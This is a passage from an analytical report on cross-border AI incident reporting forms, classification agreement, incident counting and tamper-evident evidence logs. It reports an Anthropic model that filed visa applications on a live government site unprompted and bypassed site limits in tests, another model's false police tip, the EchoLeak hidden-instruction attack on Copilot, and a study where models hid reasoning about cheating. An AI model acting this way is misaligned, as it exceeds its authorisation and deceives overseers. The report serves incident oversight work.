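The high-risk form records timing best of the five. It asks when the event happened and when the company detected it, realised it was reportable and filed the report. Those are nearly the four dates an authority needs to apply its own deadline. The OECD form asks only for the date of first known occurrence, so an authority could not tell from it whether a company took two days or two months to notice. The high-risk form's "end date" is still ambiguous because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, the Commission does not define it. It might mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. For example, DoseHelp could switch off its answers about doses on a Thursday while the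 child stayed in hospital for another week. Sidhu and colleagues' own template defines the end date as when the system returned to normal.

The part of the Commission's form that identifies the system seems to be adapted from a form for physical products. It has fields for serial, batch and firmware numbers, and one field still refers to the "manufacturer", where the AI Act would say "provider". These fields would suit a hospital scanner, but a language model that runs in a data centre has no batch number, and its software version is probably the only one of these details that would help a foreign investigator. Existing databases are worse in this respect. When Agarwal and Nene compared AIAAIC with the AI Incident Database in 2024, neither had a field for the version, so researchers could not search for all incidents involving a particular release.

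The forms also differ on how soon they require a cause. The OECD's form requires reporters to choose from set answers straight away, while the Commission leaves root causes to the final report. The Commission's approach seems more realistic for a company that has known about the event for two days. One of the OECD's categories is too broad to be of much use because it combines overreliance with intentional misuse. The examples from Perset and colleagues put a physician who accepts a wrong treatment from a diagnostic tool in the same category as someone who uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent. A regulator would respond to those cases very differently. CSET separates technical factors from human and organisational ones, partly to help distinguish deliberate harm from accidents.

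Harm is the easiest part to translate between forms. CSET took its seven types from the OECD, and the research lists all have categories for physical, psychological, environmental, reputational and economic harm. Other categories could be converted in only one direction. Sidhu and colleagues list discrimination and privacy violations separately. Both could go under the OECD's "human or fundamental rights", but an OECD record would not show which of the two had occurred. The Commission's classes follow the legal definition of a serious incident, so reputational damage would have to go under "all other reportable incidents". The Commission's form also has no severity scale, presumably because the law already requires the incident to be serious.

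CSET and the OECD also classify cases without harm differently. The OECD treats near misses as a kind of hazard, while CSET separates the two. CSET gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a stop sign when no other car is at the junction. This is a near miss because an event occurred, whereas a hazard is an unsafe condition that has not yet led to any event. CSET would require near misses to be reported and leave hazards to voluntary schemes. An authority could not apply that rule to records that label both as "hazard".

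The Commission's field for people affected covers only the estimated number of users. In the DoseHelp case, the parent was the user, but the child took the overdose. A company that read the field literally would enter "1", meaning the parent, and would have to mention the child in the description. Sidhu and colleagues avoid this problem by counting users and non-users separately.

The Commission's form is again the most thorough on corrective action. It covers what the provider has done, what it still intends to investigate, and whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and still considers it adequate. Agarwal and Nene's schema has no field for corrective action. It is for databases that outsiders fill in largely from news stories, and outsiders often do not know what a company changed.

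The AI Incident Database takes another approach, which is to add classifications to a record after someone has submitted it. Its own core record is short, with a title, description, date, and the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. Annotators can then apply several taxonomies to the same incident:

- The CSET harm taxonomy separates tangible harm, which must involve an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. The OECD counts 70 criteria in it.
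- Goals, Methods and Failures, with 18 criteria, covers what the system was for, which technology it used and why it failed. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential".
- A causal taxonomy from MIT covers whether a human or an AI system caused the event, whether it was intentional and when it happened. A companion taxonomy sorts incidents into seven domains of risk and 24 subdomains.

Applying so many categories takes a lot of work, and Sidhu and colleagues report that no taxonomy yet covers the whole database.

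### Entering the visa applications in two forms

The 20 visa applications that an Anthropic model filed on a live US government site are a good test of these forms, because they caused so little harm. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model filed one application in May and 19 in August, all for nonimmigrant visas. Reviewers later found them in the test transcripts. Anthropic told US officials in early October. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

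The table shows how well the OECD form and the Commission's high-risk form would record the episode if Anthropic filled them in using everything it knows. The model is general-purpose, so any report due to the EU would go on the Commission's other form, but the high-risk form is included here as an example of a form for products. "Exact" means that a field fits the fact, and "approximate" means that some of the fact is lost. "Missing" means that the form has no specific field for the fact, and "untranslatable" means that the field exists but none of its set answers is true.

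| Fact | OECD form | EU high-risk form |
|---|---|---|
| A model filed 20 incomplete applications on a live site | Exact: title and description | Exact: description |
| It filed one in May and 19 in August | Approximate: only the first date | Approximate: a range from May to August |
| The day reviewers found them | Missing | Exact |
| The model's name and version | Exact | Approximate: also has a field for an EU registration number, which a model under test would not have |
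| The model was under test | Untranslatable: the narrowest option for deployment is a pilot project | Missing |
| A practice copy of the form had failed to load | Approximate: "human error" or "direct cause", with a note | Exact: open text on causes |
| Nobody told the model to use the real site | Approximate: a high level of autonomy | Missing |
| A government department received the forms | Exact: "government" as a stakeholder | Untranslatable: the department was not a user |
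| No clear harm followed | Untranslatable: no option for "none" | Untranslatable: no class fits |
| How serious it was | Approximate: "hazard" | Missing |
| Anthropic cut live web access | Exact: "prevention" | Exact: preventive action |
| Anthropic informed the White House and the agencies | Missing | Approximate: expects a law under which it reported |
| Transcripts of the tests | Exact: upload button | Missing |

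The description box in either form could hold all of these facts, so a careful reader would lose very little. But an official who wanted to find or count every case of a model exceeding its instructions during a test could not pick out this one by filtering either set of records. The OECD's autonomy scale describes how much a system can do without a person, not whether it did something it should not have.

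The OECD's compulsory harm field is especially awkward for hazards, which the framework covers as well as incidents. A person reporting an event that harmed nobody still has to choose a type of harm or write "none" under "other". Some will choose the harm that might have followed, and a later reader could take it for harm that occurred. The Commission's form, by contrast, lets a company close a case as "Final (Non-reportable incident)" and explain why, which would leave a useful record of how the company read the law.

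The published accounts of the episode also show how hard matching can be. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. It does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes The New York Times, which named the State Department and covered the visa forms, attempts to get into other government websites and a false tip to the Philadelphia police in a single sentence. EconoTimes adds that a different model sent the tip. Two people, one working from Anthropic's list and the other from the newspaper, could easily create records with different titles and numbers of incidents.

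Anthropic had a fair reason for leaving the names out, and other companies will have similar reasons. A shared format should let them mark a field as withheld and say why. Otherwise a foreign authority cannot tell whether the sender lacks the information or is withholding it, or whether it is worth asking for.

### Free text and fixed categories

Fixed categories are easy to count, and an authority has to translate them into its own language only once. Perset and colleagues prefer them where possible because they make reports more consistent. But AI categories quickly become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues note that a taxonomy of AI methods written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

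Free text can describe something that nobody foresaw, but how useful it is depends heavily on the writer. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions without enough guidance may produce uninformative answers, so their template includes instructions. In one box, the writer is asked to describe what the system visibly did and leave out causes. Another is for suspected causes, with a reminder to consider both technical and organisational ones. The Commission's high-risk form has a single box for what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause. DoseHelp would probably write there that a unit error in M-7 had caused an overdose, and an official abroad would have to work out how much of that was evidence and how much was the company's opinion.

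If a form has room for only a written description or a set of categories, the description is probably the safer choice, because someone can categorise a good description years later but can't reconstruct it from a ticked box. Software is making later categorisation easier. Sidhu and colleagues cite Mylius (2024), who used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. Most forms have room for both, and CSET suggests recording harm as a set of categories with a written description. The categories will support comparisons between countries only if different people choose the same ones for the same event, which is far from certain.

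### A short core or one long form

The AI Incident Database's experience is an argument for keeping the compulsory part of a form short. Editors who care about the subject have not managed to apply a 70-field taxonomy to every incident, so a busy official is unlikely to complete one either. Drug regulators already accept reports with only a handful of required fields. The argument for a long form is that some details, such as which tools an agent had access to, are easy to record in the first week but hard to recover later, and companies may not volunteer them if the fields are optional.

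Much of this conflict goes away if the fields depend on who is reporting and when. CSET proposes that companies complete the full list and members of the public complete a shorter one, with little more than the system, the event and its circumstances. Reporting in stages also helps. The Commission's high-risk form provides for initial, follow-up and final reports, with a field for when to expect the next one.

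Sidhu and colleagues' template makes the start date compulsory but lets the reporter mark it as known, estimated or unknown. The parent in the DoseHelp case could therefore submit a report without knowing exactly when the app gave its answer. A blank optional field is harder to interpret than "unknown", because the reporter may not have known the answer, may have had nothing to declare or may have skipped the field. Some people will tick "unknown" to save time, but an authority can at least count how often a company does so.

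A reasonable core might therefore consist of the OECD's seven compulsory fields, with "none" allowed as a type of harm, and a few additions: the dates of the event and its detection, the country, the names and versions of both the app and the model, the organisations behind them, and the reference numbers of any other reports. Every added field would accept "unknown" or "withheld". This list is longer than the OECD's, but a company could fill it in within an hour or so.

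Other details could go in extensions for particular kinds of incident. An extension for AI agents would cover most of the details missing from the two forms in the visa case, including whether the model was under test, what its instructions were and which limits it crossed. The taxonomy that Agarwal and Nene designed for telecoms and energy networks could be another. Its categories for the part of the network that failed, such as a base station or a fibre-optic link, would be useless in a report about medicines. An authority that did not use an extension could ignore it and still read the core.

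It is uncertain whether countries would use even a short core. Perset and colleagues encouraged national authorities to test the OECD framework, but it is unclear how many have. The European Commission (2025) wrote in its draft guidance that incident monitoring under the AI Act seeks to align with the OECD framework "wherever possible", and a Commission official co-chaired the expert group that oversaw the framework. Even so, the Commission's draft form classifies harm differently and has no field for supporting material, which the OECD made compulsory.

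The OECD planned to test the framework on its own monitor, AIM, by accepting public reports and tagging news stories with the same criteria. In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues still described AIM as drawing on news media, and named AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database as the repositories that accept public submissions. If that is still the case, the framework has not yet been tested as planned. News stories alone would be a poor substitute, because journalists usually report who was harmed and how badly, but seldom which version of a model was running.

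## Whether different people classify the same incident alike

To find out whether people fill in a form the same way, researchers have them classify the same incidents separately and measure how often they agree.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

Suppose two authorities read the same 100 incident reports and mark each one as serious or not serious.

| | B: serious | B: not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
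| A: serious | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A: not serious | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They give the same answer on 85 reports, so their percentage agreement is 85%. That sounds good, but most of the incidents are not serious, and two officials who ticked "not serious" most of the time without reading anything would also agree often. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

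Authority A calls 20% of the reports serious and Authority B calls 15% serious. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, both would say "serious" for 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of reports and "not serious" for 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%, so chance agreement is 71%. Their observed agreement is 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Kappa is a fairer measure here than the raw 85%, because both authorities said "serious" for only 10 of the 25 reports that at least one of them called serious.

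Kappa can also understate agreement when one answer is rare. If each authority had called half the reports serious, the same 85% agreement would have given a κ of 0.70. If A had marked no reports as serious and B had marked three, they would have agreed on 97% of them, but κ would have been 0. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports κ scores of zero that arose this way, and also gives Gwet's AC1, a related statistic that is less sensitive to such imbalances. Serious incidents are rare, so authorities that test their agreement should publish the full table along with κ.

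### How well people agree on AI incidents

Several research groups have published agreement scores. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 incidents involving children. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) sorted how companies and authorities responded to incidents, and *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) labelled incidents from the news. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) looked for the root causes of failures in services that run AI models. In *Farsight* (2024), raters judged harms that planned AI applications might cause.

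| Study | What people classified | Sample for the test | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Root cause, four categories | 31 incidents | κ 0.89 |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | Response, 32 categories, up to five per record | 300 records | κ 0.76 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Risk level, cause and subject area | 2,285 incidents | κ 0.74 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Type of harm | 150 incidents | α 0.73 |
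| Jiao and colleagues | How the system failed | The same 150 | α 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Whether to flag a plausible worst case | The same 150 | κ 0.58 |
| *Farsight* | Severity, four-point scale | 895 possible harms, three raters each | κ 0.09 |

Krippendorff's α is a measure of agreement related to kappa. By Krippendorff's convention, scores above 0.80 support firm conclusions and scores from 0.67 to 0.80 support only tentative ones. Only the root-cause classifications scored above 0.80. The engineers had only four categories to choose from, and two of them had already tested the rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents and revised it where they disagreed. Officials in different countries would rarely have had that much practice together.

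Some of the middling scores also overstate how much people agree. Zhang and colleagues' experts started from labels suggested by a language model, which probably pulled them towards the same answers. Popchanovska and colleagues' two annotators chose the same set of labels for only 27% of records. Their κ is much higher because it is calculated separately for each label, and most labels plainly do not apply to most records. A search for one type of response would therefore work fairly well, but two people's complete records of the same event would usually differ.

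The severity score is the most worrying because reporting thresholds depend on words like "serious". The *Farsight* raters were judging harms that had not happened, so officials with a hospital record should do better. But none of these studies had officials from two countries apply a legal threshold to the same incidents, which is the evidence most needed for a shared format.

People tend to classify an incident differently when two categories both fit. Jiao and colleagues' coders had the most trouble distinguishing improper use from malicious use, and a breach of social norms from a breach of rules. In one of their cases, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The coders classified the harm as a loss of rights because nobody was physically injured. Another coder could reasonably have chosen psychological harm, and only a written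 rule would settle which category applies.

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that clearer definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it, partly because annotators differ in culture and personal history. That variation would presumably be greater across borders. Intangible harms are especially hard to classify because an editor often can't tell whether the harm occurred or only could have.

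Annotators using one of the database's taxonomies save the passage they relied on and their reason for choosing a label. An authority abroad that received both could see why DoseHelp's regulator had ticked "serious" and change the label if its own rules differed.

### Language models as coders

Language models now agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, and often better. Popchanovska and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the same instructions as their two annotators. The model's agreement was 0.84 with one annotator and 0.88 with the other, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.76. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues had people and a model judge whether incidents matched a set description. Agreement between people averaged 0.56 for self-driving cars and 0.68 for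 chatbots, while agreement between the model and people averaged 0.69 and 0.81. They caution that they tested one model, once, with only three or four human raters per topic. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which covers risks in company documents rather than incidents, reports agreement of 0.64 to 0.88 between model and human, and 0.43 to 0.72 between two humans.

A model can agree with two people more than they agree with each other, probably because the model gives the most common answer and each person departs from it in different cases. If two people each depart from the common answer to a yes-or-no question 10% of the time, independently, they will disagree with each other in 18% of cases but with the model in only 10%.

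High agreement does not make the labels right, though. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested matched the experts on the EU AI Act's risk levels only 50 to 54% of the time, compared with over 90% on whether the problem arose before or after deployment. Popchanovska and colleagues also checked the summaries their model worked from and found 86.7% of the statements faithful to the source article. Most of the errors were missing hedges or attributions, which could make an allegation read as fact, and they were concentrated in articles not written in English. This is a weakness in a tool meant to compare countries.

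It would be sensible to run one model, with the same instructions, on the written descriptions from every country and have officials review the cases where its label differs from the original. The record would need to name the model and its version, because changing the model could change the totals even if the incidents stayed the same.

### A stress test of escalation criteria

Disagreement over an incident's category matters most when the category decides whether anyone acts. In their test of international escalation, Gomez and colleagues applied eight criteria in sequence to each of ten incidents. The three possible outcomes were "escalate" (five incidents), "alert" (two) and "discard" (three).

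| Criterion | What happened in the test |
|---|---|
| 1. AI was a cause | Nobody could answer this for a single chatbot conversation or image |
| 2. The subject is not excluded | Military targeting dropped out |
| 3. Immediate danger, such as stolen model weights or loss of control | Caught state-sponsored cyber-espionage but missed mass deepfakes |
| 4. Shared cause with earlier incidents | Caught deepfakes and psychological harm by grouping cases |
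| 5. Severe harm in a recognised category | Missed both of these when applied to individual cases |
| 6. Spread across borders | Always met by continuous, worldwide harm, so no help in deciding when to act |
| 7. Irreversible harm across borders | Helped to escalate Russian influence campaigns |
| 8. Near miss | Caught an exposed database on a platform for AI agents |

Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised deepfakes an hour at the peak. A single image might score 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, below the 4 needed to escalate. The assessors reached that level only by treating the images as one cluster. EU and Californian rules assess incidents individually, so they could miss such a case.

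The severity scale was still hard to apply. Gomez and colleagues write that neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to combine those scores. The decision to escalate therefore depended heavily on the assessors' judgment of the cluster as a whole, and another team might well have stopped at 3. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may differ and suggest exercises with several groups.

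They conclude that detection needs a trigger, which can work only if someone holds the data and there are agreed definitions of harm, severity and the unit to count. If no category covers emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, nobody can grade its severity and no threshold will catch it. For harms that continue at a low level across millions of users, they propose that developers track the rate and report an abnormal rise, much as banks monitor losses from fraud. This seems more practical than looking for a single event, but companies would first have to measure the same thing.

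### One incident or many

Two authorities that agree on every category can still count different numbers of incidents. Suppose the unit error in model M-7 reaches users through five apps and injures 40 children in three countries. A model regulator might record one incident, a product regulator five and a health ministry 40.

The AI Incident Database uses the term "variant" for an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already on file. The database would hold one main entry with the variants attached. This works less well when an incident's boundaries are unclear. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues point out that it is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended, and that an editor could record one scandal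 or a separate incident for each family. A shared record could avoid forcing this choice by giving separate counts of underlying faults, affected products and injured people.

Databases built from news stories also count coverage rather than the incidents themselves. The OECD's monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so Mengesha and colleagues warn that it may record a story that resurfaces later as a new incident. AI stories often resurface, for instance when a family sues. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean reporting delay of 170 days for 75 incidents with self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database.

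The effect on totals can be large. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general trends, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database, which people edit, has fewer duplicates, but a single entry can cover thousands of people. Its 12 matches for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all from two entries.

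Software can merge duplicate reports, but it sometimes splits one incident into several or combines separate incidents into one. Zhang and colleagues' system was fairly accurate overall, but it sorted reports of 351 real incidents into 476 groups. It added a report to a group only if the report matched every other report there. Under a looser rule that required only one match, chains of similar stories merged into a single "incident" of more than 260,000 reports.

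### Comparing countries

In the example of the two authorities, A would publish 20 serious incidents and B 15. A's country would appear to have a third more, although both authorities had read the same 100 reports. Different counting rules, as in the M-7 example, can distort the comparison much further. News-based totals are also inflated for countries whose press covers AI closely, and Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based databases over-represent dramatic events reported in English.

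Even clean counts are of little use for judging safety without a measure of how much a system is used. Mengesha and colleagues' SORT framework requires analysts to specify the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe before they count anything. For self-driving cars in the United States, they found 537 reported crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Their estimate of the distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from around 9.4 to 5.4. A reader who saw only the counts would think the cars had become more dangerous. For DoseHelp, the equivalent measure might be how many children need hospital treatment per million dosing answers in a year, and only the companies could supply the number of answers.

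Trends within one country are safer to use than comparisons between countries. If an authority keeps its definitions and methods the same, much of its bias affects each year equally and cancels out when years are compared, but two countries have different biases that do not cancel. Before publishing a joint ranking, officials from both countries should at least agree on what counts as one incident, test their consistency by separately classifying the same hundred or so records, and publish the test results next to the totals.

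## What evidence of an incident has to contain

Even if officials in two countries agree on every category in the DoseHelp report, they need the evidence record behind it to find out why the app recommended ten times the correct dose. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public incident databases lack activity logs, system details and information about tools. They propose what information companies should report and keep for AI agents, which act through tools such as a browser or a payment account.

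### Matching evidence to causes

Suppose DoseHelp works as a simple agent. The parent enters the child's weight, 12 kg. The app looks up the drug in an online database, which gives a dose of 15 mg per kg. The model M-7 then calculates the dose. The correct dose is 180 mg, but the app recommends 1,800 mg.

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors are part of the product, so they are the same for every user. They include the training data and methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that assembles the model's inputs and connects its outputs to tools). Contextual factors come from the particular task and its surroundings, such as a vague request, a faulty tool or a web page with hidden malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task, such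 as overlooking an input, misunderstanding it, choosing a bad course of action or carrying out a good one badly. The term does not imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

A system, contextual or cognitive factor could explain the overdose. The scaffolding might have dropped a decimal point and turned "15.0" into "150" before the figure reached M-7, which would be a system factor. The database might have contained the wrong figure, which would be a contextual factor. Or M-7 might have received the right figure and mishandled the units, which would be a cognitive factor. The parent would see the same answer in each case, but a different company might have to fix the fault. Causes can also combine, since M-7's training may be the reason it handles units badly.

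The table shows which evidence helps identify each cause, and whether Ezell and colleagues would put that evidence in the incident report or leave it in the company's files.

| Evidence | Causes it can reveal | Include in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompts and scaffolding logs reveal system factors, user prompts and outside information reveal contextual ones, and the model's reasoning and actions help with all three | Redacted extracts, such as tool outputs that do not identify the user | Every input and output of each component, with times and anonymised user and session numbers |
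| System documentation and access | Mainly system factors, though settings and access to the model help reconstruct any incident | Exact model and system versions, links to published documentation, settings that are not sensitive | Training methods, test results, a log of changes and a secure way to examine the model |
| Information about tools | Contextual factors | Each tool's name, version, functions and access requirements | What the agent tried to do with the tool, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

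EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how little an outsider can establish without the information in the last column. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public advisories that the scaffolding had blocked neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. The advisories did not show whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's, or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway, two failures that might need different fixes.

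The model's reasoning trace, the text it generates while working through a task, might settle this question, but it does not always match the process that produced the answer. Ezell and colleagues also cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. A record that includes a trace should therefore state whether the developer trained the model on such traces.

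Other parties will hold some of the evidence. The settings and permissions may be on the parent's phone, and the database operator may have its own log of the figure it returned. That log would be the best check on DoseHelp's account.

Companies also delete logs. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can have nothing stored. Anthropic took about two months to detect the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so a 30-day log would have expired by then. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, for example when an agent can make purchases or helps with financial decisions. The same reasoning seems to apply to advice on children's medicines.

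### Versions, settings and models that disappear

A conversation log is hard to interpret unless the reader knows exactly which system produced it. A model name such as "M-7" may not be precise enough, because developers often let customers request a model by a general name that always refers to the current version. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2026) for a NIST workshop list data updates, retraining and the response to an earlier incident among the points at which things can go wrong.

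Even the developer may struggle to tell which changes to a model caused a problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI suspected that several changes may have caused the problem in combination, though each had looked beneficial. An investigator would need a list of all these changes.

A model's instructions can also change while the model stays the same. In May 2025, an altered system prompt led xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A record with only the model's version would have omitted the cause. The scaffolding needs its own version number for the same reason.

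Another difficulty is that the same question can produce different answers. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software usually picks among them partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words, and a number called the seed fixes the sequence of random choices. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include both. Knowing these values makes an answer easier to reproduce but does not guarantee it, because small differences in how a data centre processes requests can also change the output.

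Failing to reproduce an error is often weak evidence that it did not happen. If M-7 makes the unit error in 2% of runs, an investigator who repeats the question 50 times has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of never seeing it. It takes about 150 runs to bring that chance down to 5%.

Nobody can repeat the question unless the model still exists. DoseHelp only rents access to M-7, so it cannot save a copy, and the developer may change or withdraw the model before a foreign authority asks about it. Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act deals with part of this problem. A provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. DoseHelp could still switch off answers about doses straight away, but it should save its prompts, settings and code first. DoseHelp's contract with the developer would have to cover preserving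 M-7.

### Making a record tamper-evident

Once DoseHelp has saved the log, the ministry in the child's country needs a way to detect later changes to it. The usual method starts with a hash, a short value that a fixed formula calculates from a piece of data. The logging software calculates each entry's hash from that entry and the previous entry's hash, which links the entries in a chain.

A toy formula for an entry's hash adds the figure in the entry to the previous hash, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

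| Entry | Figure | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Parent enters the child's weight in kg | 12 | (0 + 12) × 37 = 444 | 444 |
| 2. Database returns the dose in mg per kg | 15 | (444 + 15) × 37 = 16,983 | 983 |
| 3. App recommends a dose in mg | 1,800 | (983 + 1,800) × 37 = 102,971 | 971 |

Suppose someone at DoseHelp changes the 15 to 150, so that the database appears to be at fault. The false entry is plausible, since 150 × 12 is 1,800. But anyone who recalculates its hash will get 978 instead of 983. If the culprit also changes the stored hash to 978, the hash of entry 3 comes out as 786 instead of 971. To hide the change, they have to recalculate every later hash, and the chain then ends in 786.

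Real systems hash the full text of each entry, including the time, with a stronger function such as SHA-256. The toy formula is easy to cheat, because changing 15 to 1,015 leaves the hash at 983. SHA-256 is designed to make finding such a substitute infeasible.

A computer can recalculate a whole chain very quickly, though, so the chain offers protection only if somebody else knows that it originally ended in 971. The remaining steps deal with this:

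1. DoseHelp signs the final hash with a private digital key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed 971. This ties the record to DoseHelp but would not stop DoseHelp from rewriting the chain and signing 786.
2. DoseHelp sends the hash to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time and its own signature. The service never sees the conversation. If DoseHelp later produces a chain that ends in 786, it will have no timestamp from the day of the incident to go with it.
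3. Whenever the file changes hands, the sender and the recipient record who they are, the time and the reason, and the recipient recalculates the hashes. This is the chain of custody. NIST's *Incident Response* lists guidance on this from the cybersecurity agency CISA, alongside NIST's own guide to preserving digital evidence.

A timestamp proves only that the chain existed by a certain time. If DoseHelp obtains one every hour, someone could still rewrite the entries added since the last timestamp without anyone noticing.

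Redaction complicates sharing records abroad. If DoseHelp removes the parent's name from an entry, the entry no longer matches its hash. DoseHelp can avoid this by hashing each field separately and computing the entry's hash from those values. It can then send the name's hash in place of the name, and the ministry can still check the rest of the entry. DoseHelp should add a long random value to the name before hashing it, because otherwise somebody could try common names until one matched. It has to set this up before the incident, which is a good reason to include the method in a shared format.

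### What a valid chain cannot prove

Even if the ministry receives a chain that ends in 971 and every signature and timestamp is valid, the log may be incomplete. If DoseHelp's voice feature does not log conversations, the chain will show no gap, because nobody created the missing entries. Cutting off the last few entries also leaves a valid chain, and the ministry can detect the cut only if it has a timestamp or an entry count from after they were written.

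The entries may also have been false from the start. If the scaffolding turned "15.0" into "150" before the logging software recorded it, entry 2 would contain 150, and the chain would preserve the error. The ministry would blame the database unless it also obtained the operator's log.

The log may also come from the wrong system. DoseHelp might by mistake hand over a log from its test copy, which runs the same version of M-7 with a different system prompt. To rule this out, the record needs a session number that also appears on the parent's phone or in the database operator's log.

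Better cryptography would not solve any of these problems. For a severe incident, the ministry should probably put less effort into checking signatures than into getting a second record that DoseHelp does not control, or at least separate logs from different parts of the system. Whether a court would admit either record is a separate question.

### Standards and official guidance

No single standard covers everything described so far, but several cover parts of it.

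| Standard or law | What it could contribute | Status | Main gap for AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27037 | How to identify, collect, acquire and preserve digital evidence | Published in 2012, as guidance | Nothing specific to models or prompts |
| CASE/UCO | Common terms and a data structure for exchanging evidence and its history | Open-source project that a community maintains | Would probably need an extension for prompts and sampling settings |
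| ISO/IEC 24970 | Requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems | Reached the draft international standard stage in 2025 | Does not replace rules on handling evidence afterwards |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | A legal duty to build logging into high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Sets no common format and does not mention hashes or signatures |

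Under ISO/IEC 27037, people who handle evidence should document what they do so that somebody else can assess it and, where possible, repeat it. An investigator can realistically repeat the copying of a hard disk, but may be unable to repeat a query to a model that has since changed.

CASE, the Cyber-investigation Analysis Standard Expression, builds on the Unified Cyber Ontology (UCO), a broader vocabulary that formally lists types of things and the relations between them. DoseHelp could use CASE to record, in a form software can read, which employee exported a file, which tool they used, and that the ministry received the file the next day. Of the four, CASE is the closest to an exchange format.

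Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It specifies what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system after its release, but for most systems it does not list what they must contain. Two providers could therefore comply and still keep very different logs. For remote biometric identification, the required minimum includes the start and end of each use and the database searched. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which may be too short for a case that takes a year to reach another country.

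European standards bodies have planned to use ISO/IEC 24970 to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. It is unclear whether the final version of the standard has been published. If its information model covers prompts and tool calls well, it would be a sensible basis for the evidence part of a common format, with CASE recording the history of each file.

In the United States, collecting, retaining and analysing evidence is the fifth of the ten key practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026. The agencies place it in the response stage, alongside containing agents and shutting them down. Grouping these steps makes sense because a shutdown can destroy evidence, and delaying the shutdown to collect evidence can let the damage continue.

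Several of the other practices determine whether there will be any evidence to collect. The agencies ask organisations to monitor for unexpected activity, validate and secure the monitors, route any network access that agents need through a monitored gateway, and give outsiders a way to report incidents. They also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, which makes it harder for agents to coordinate. But logs stored on it are lost when it is discarded, so an organisation would have to keep copying them elsewhere.

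*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the document the US government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the environments in which companies test AI models. The NSA (2026) strongly encourages all organisations that use such systems to adopt the practices. Because the practices are voluntary, an authority abroad cannot assume that an American developer has kept the evidence.

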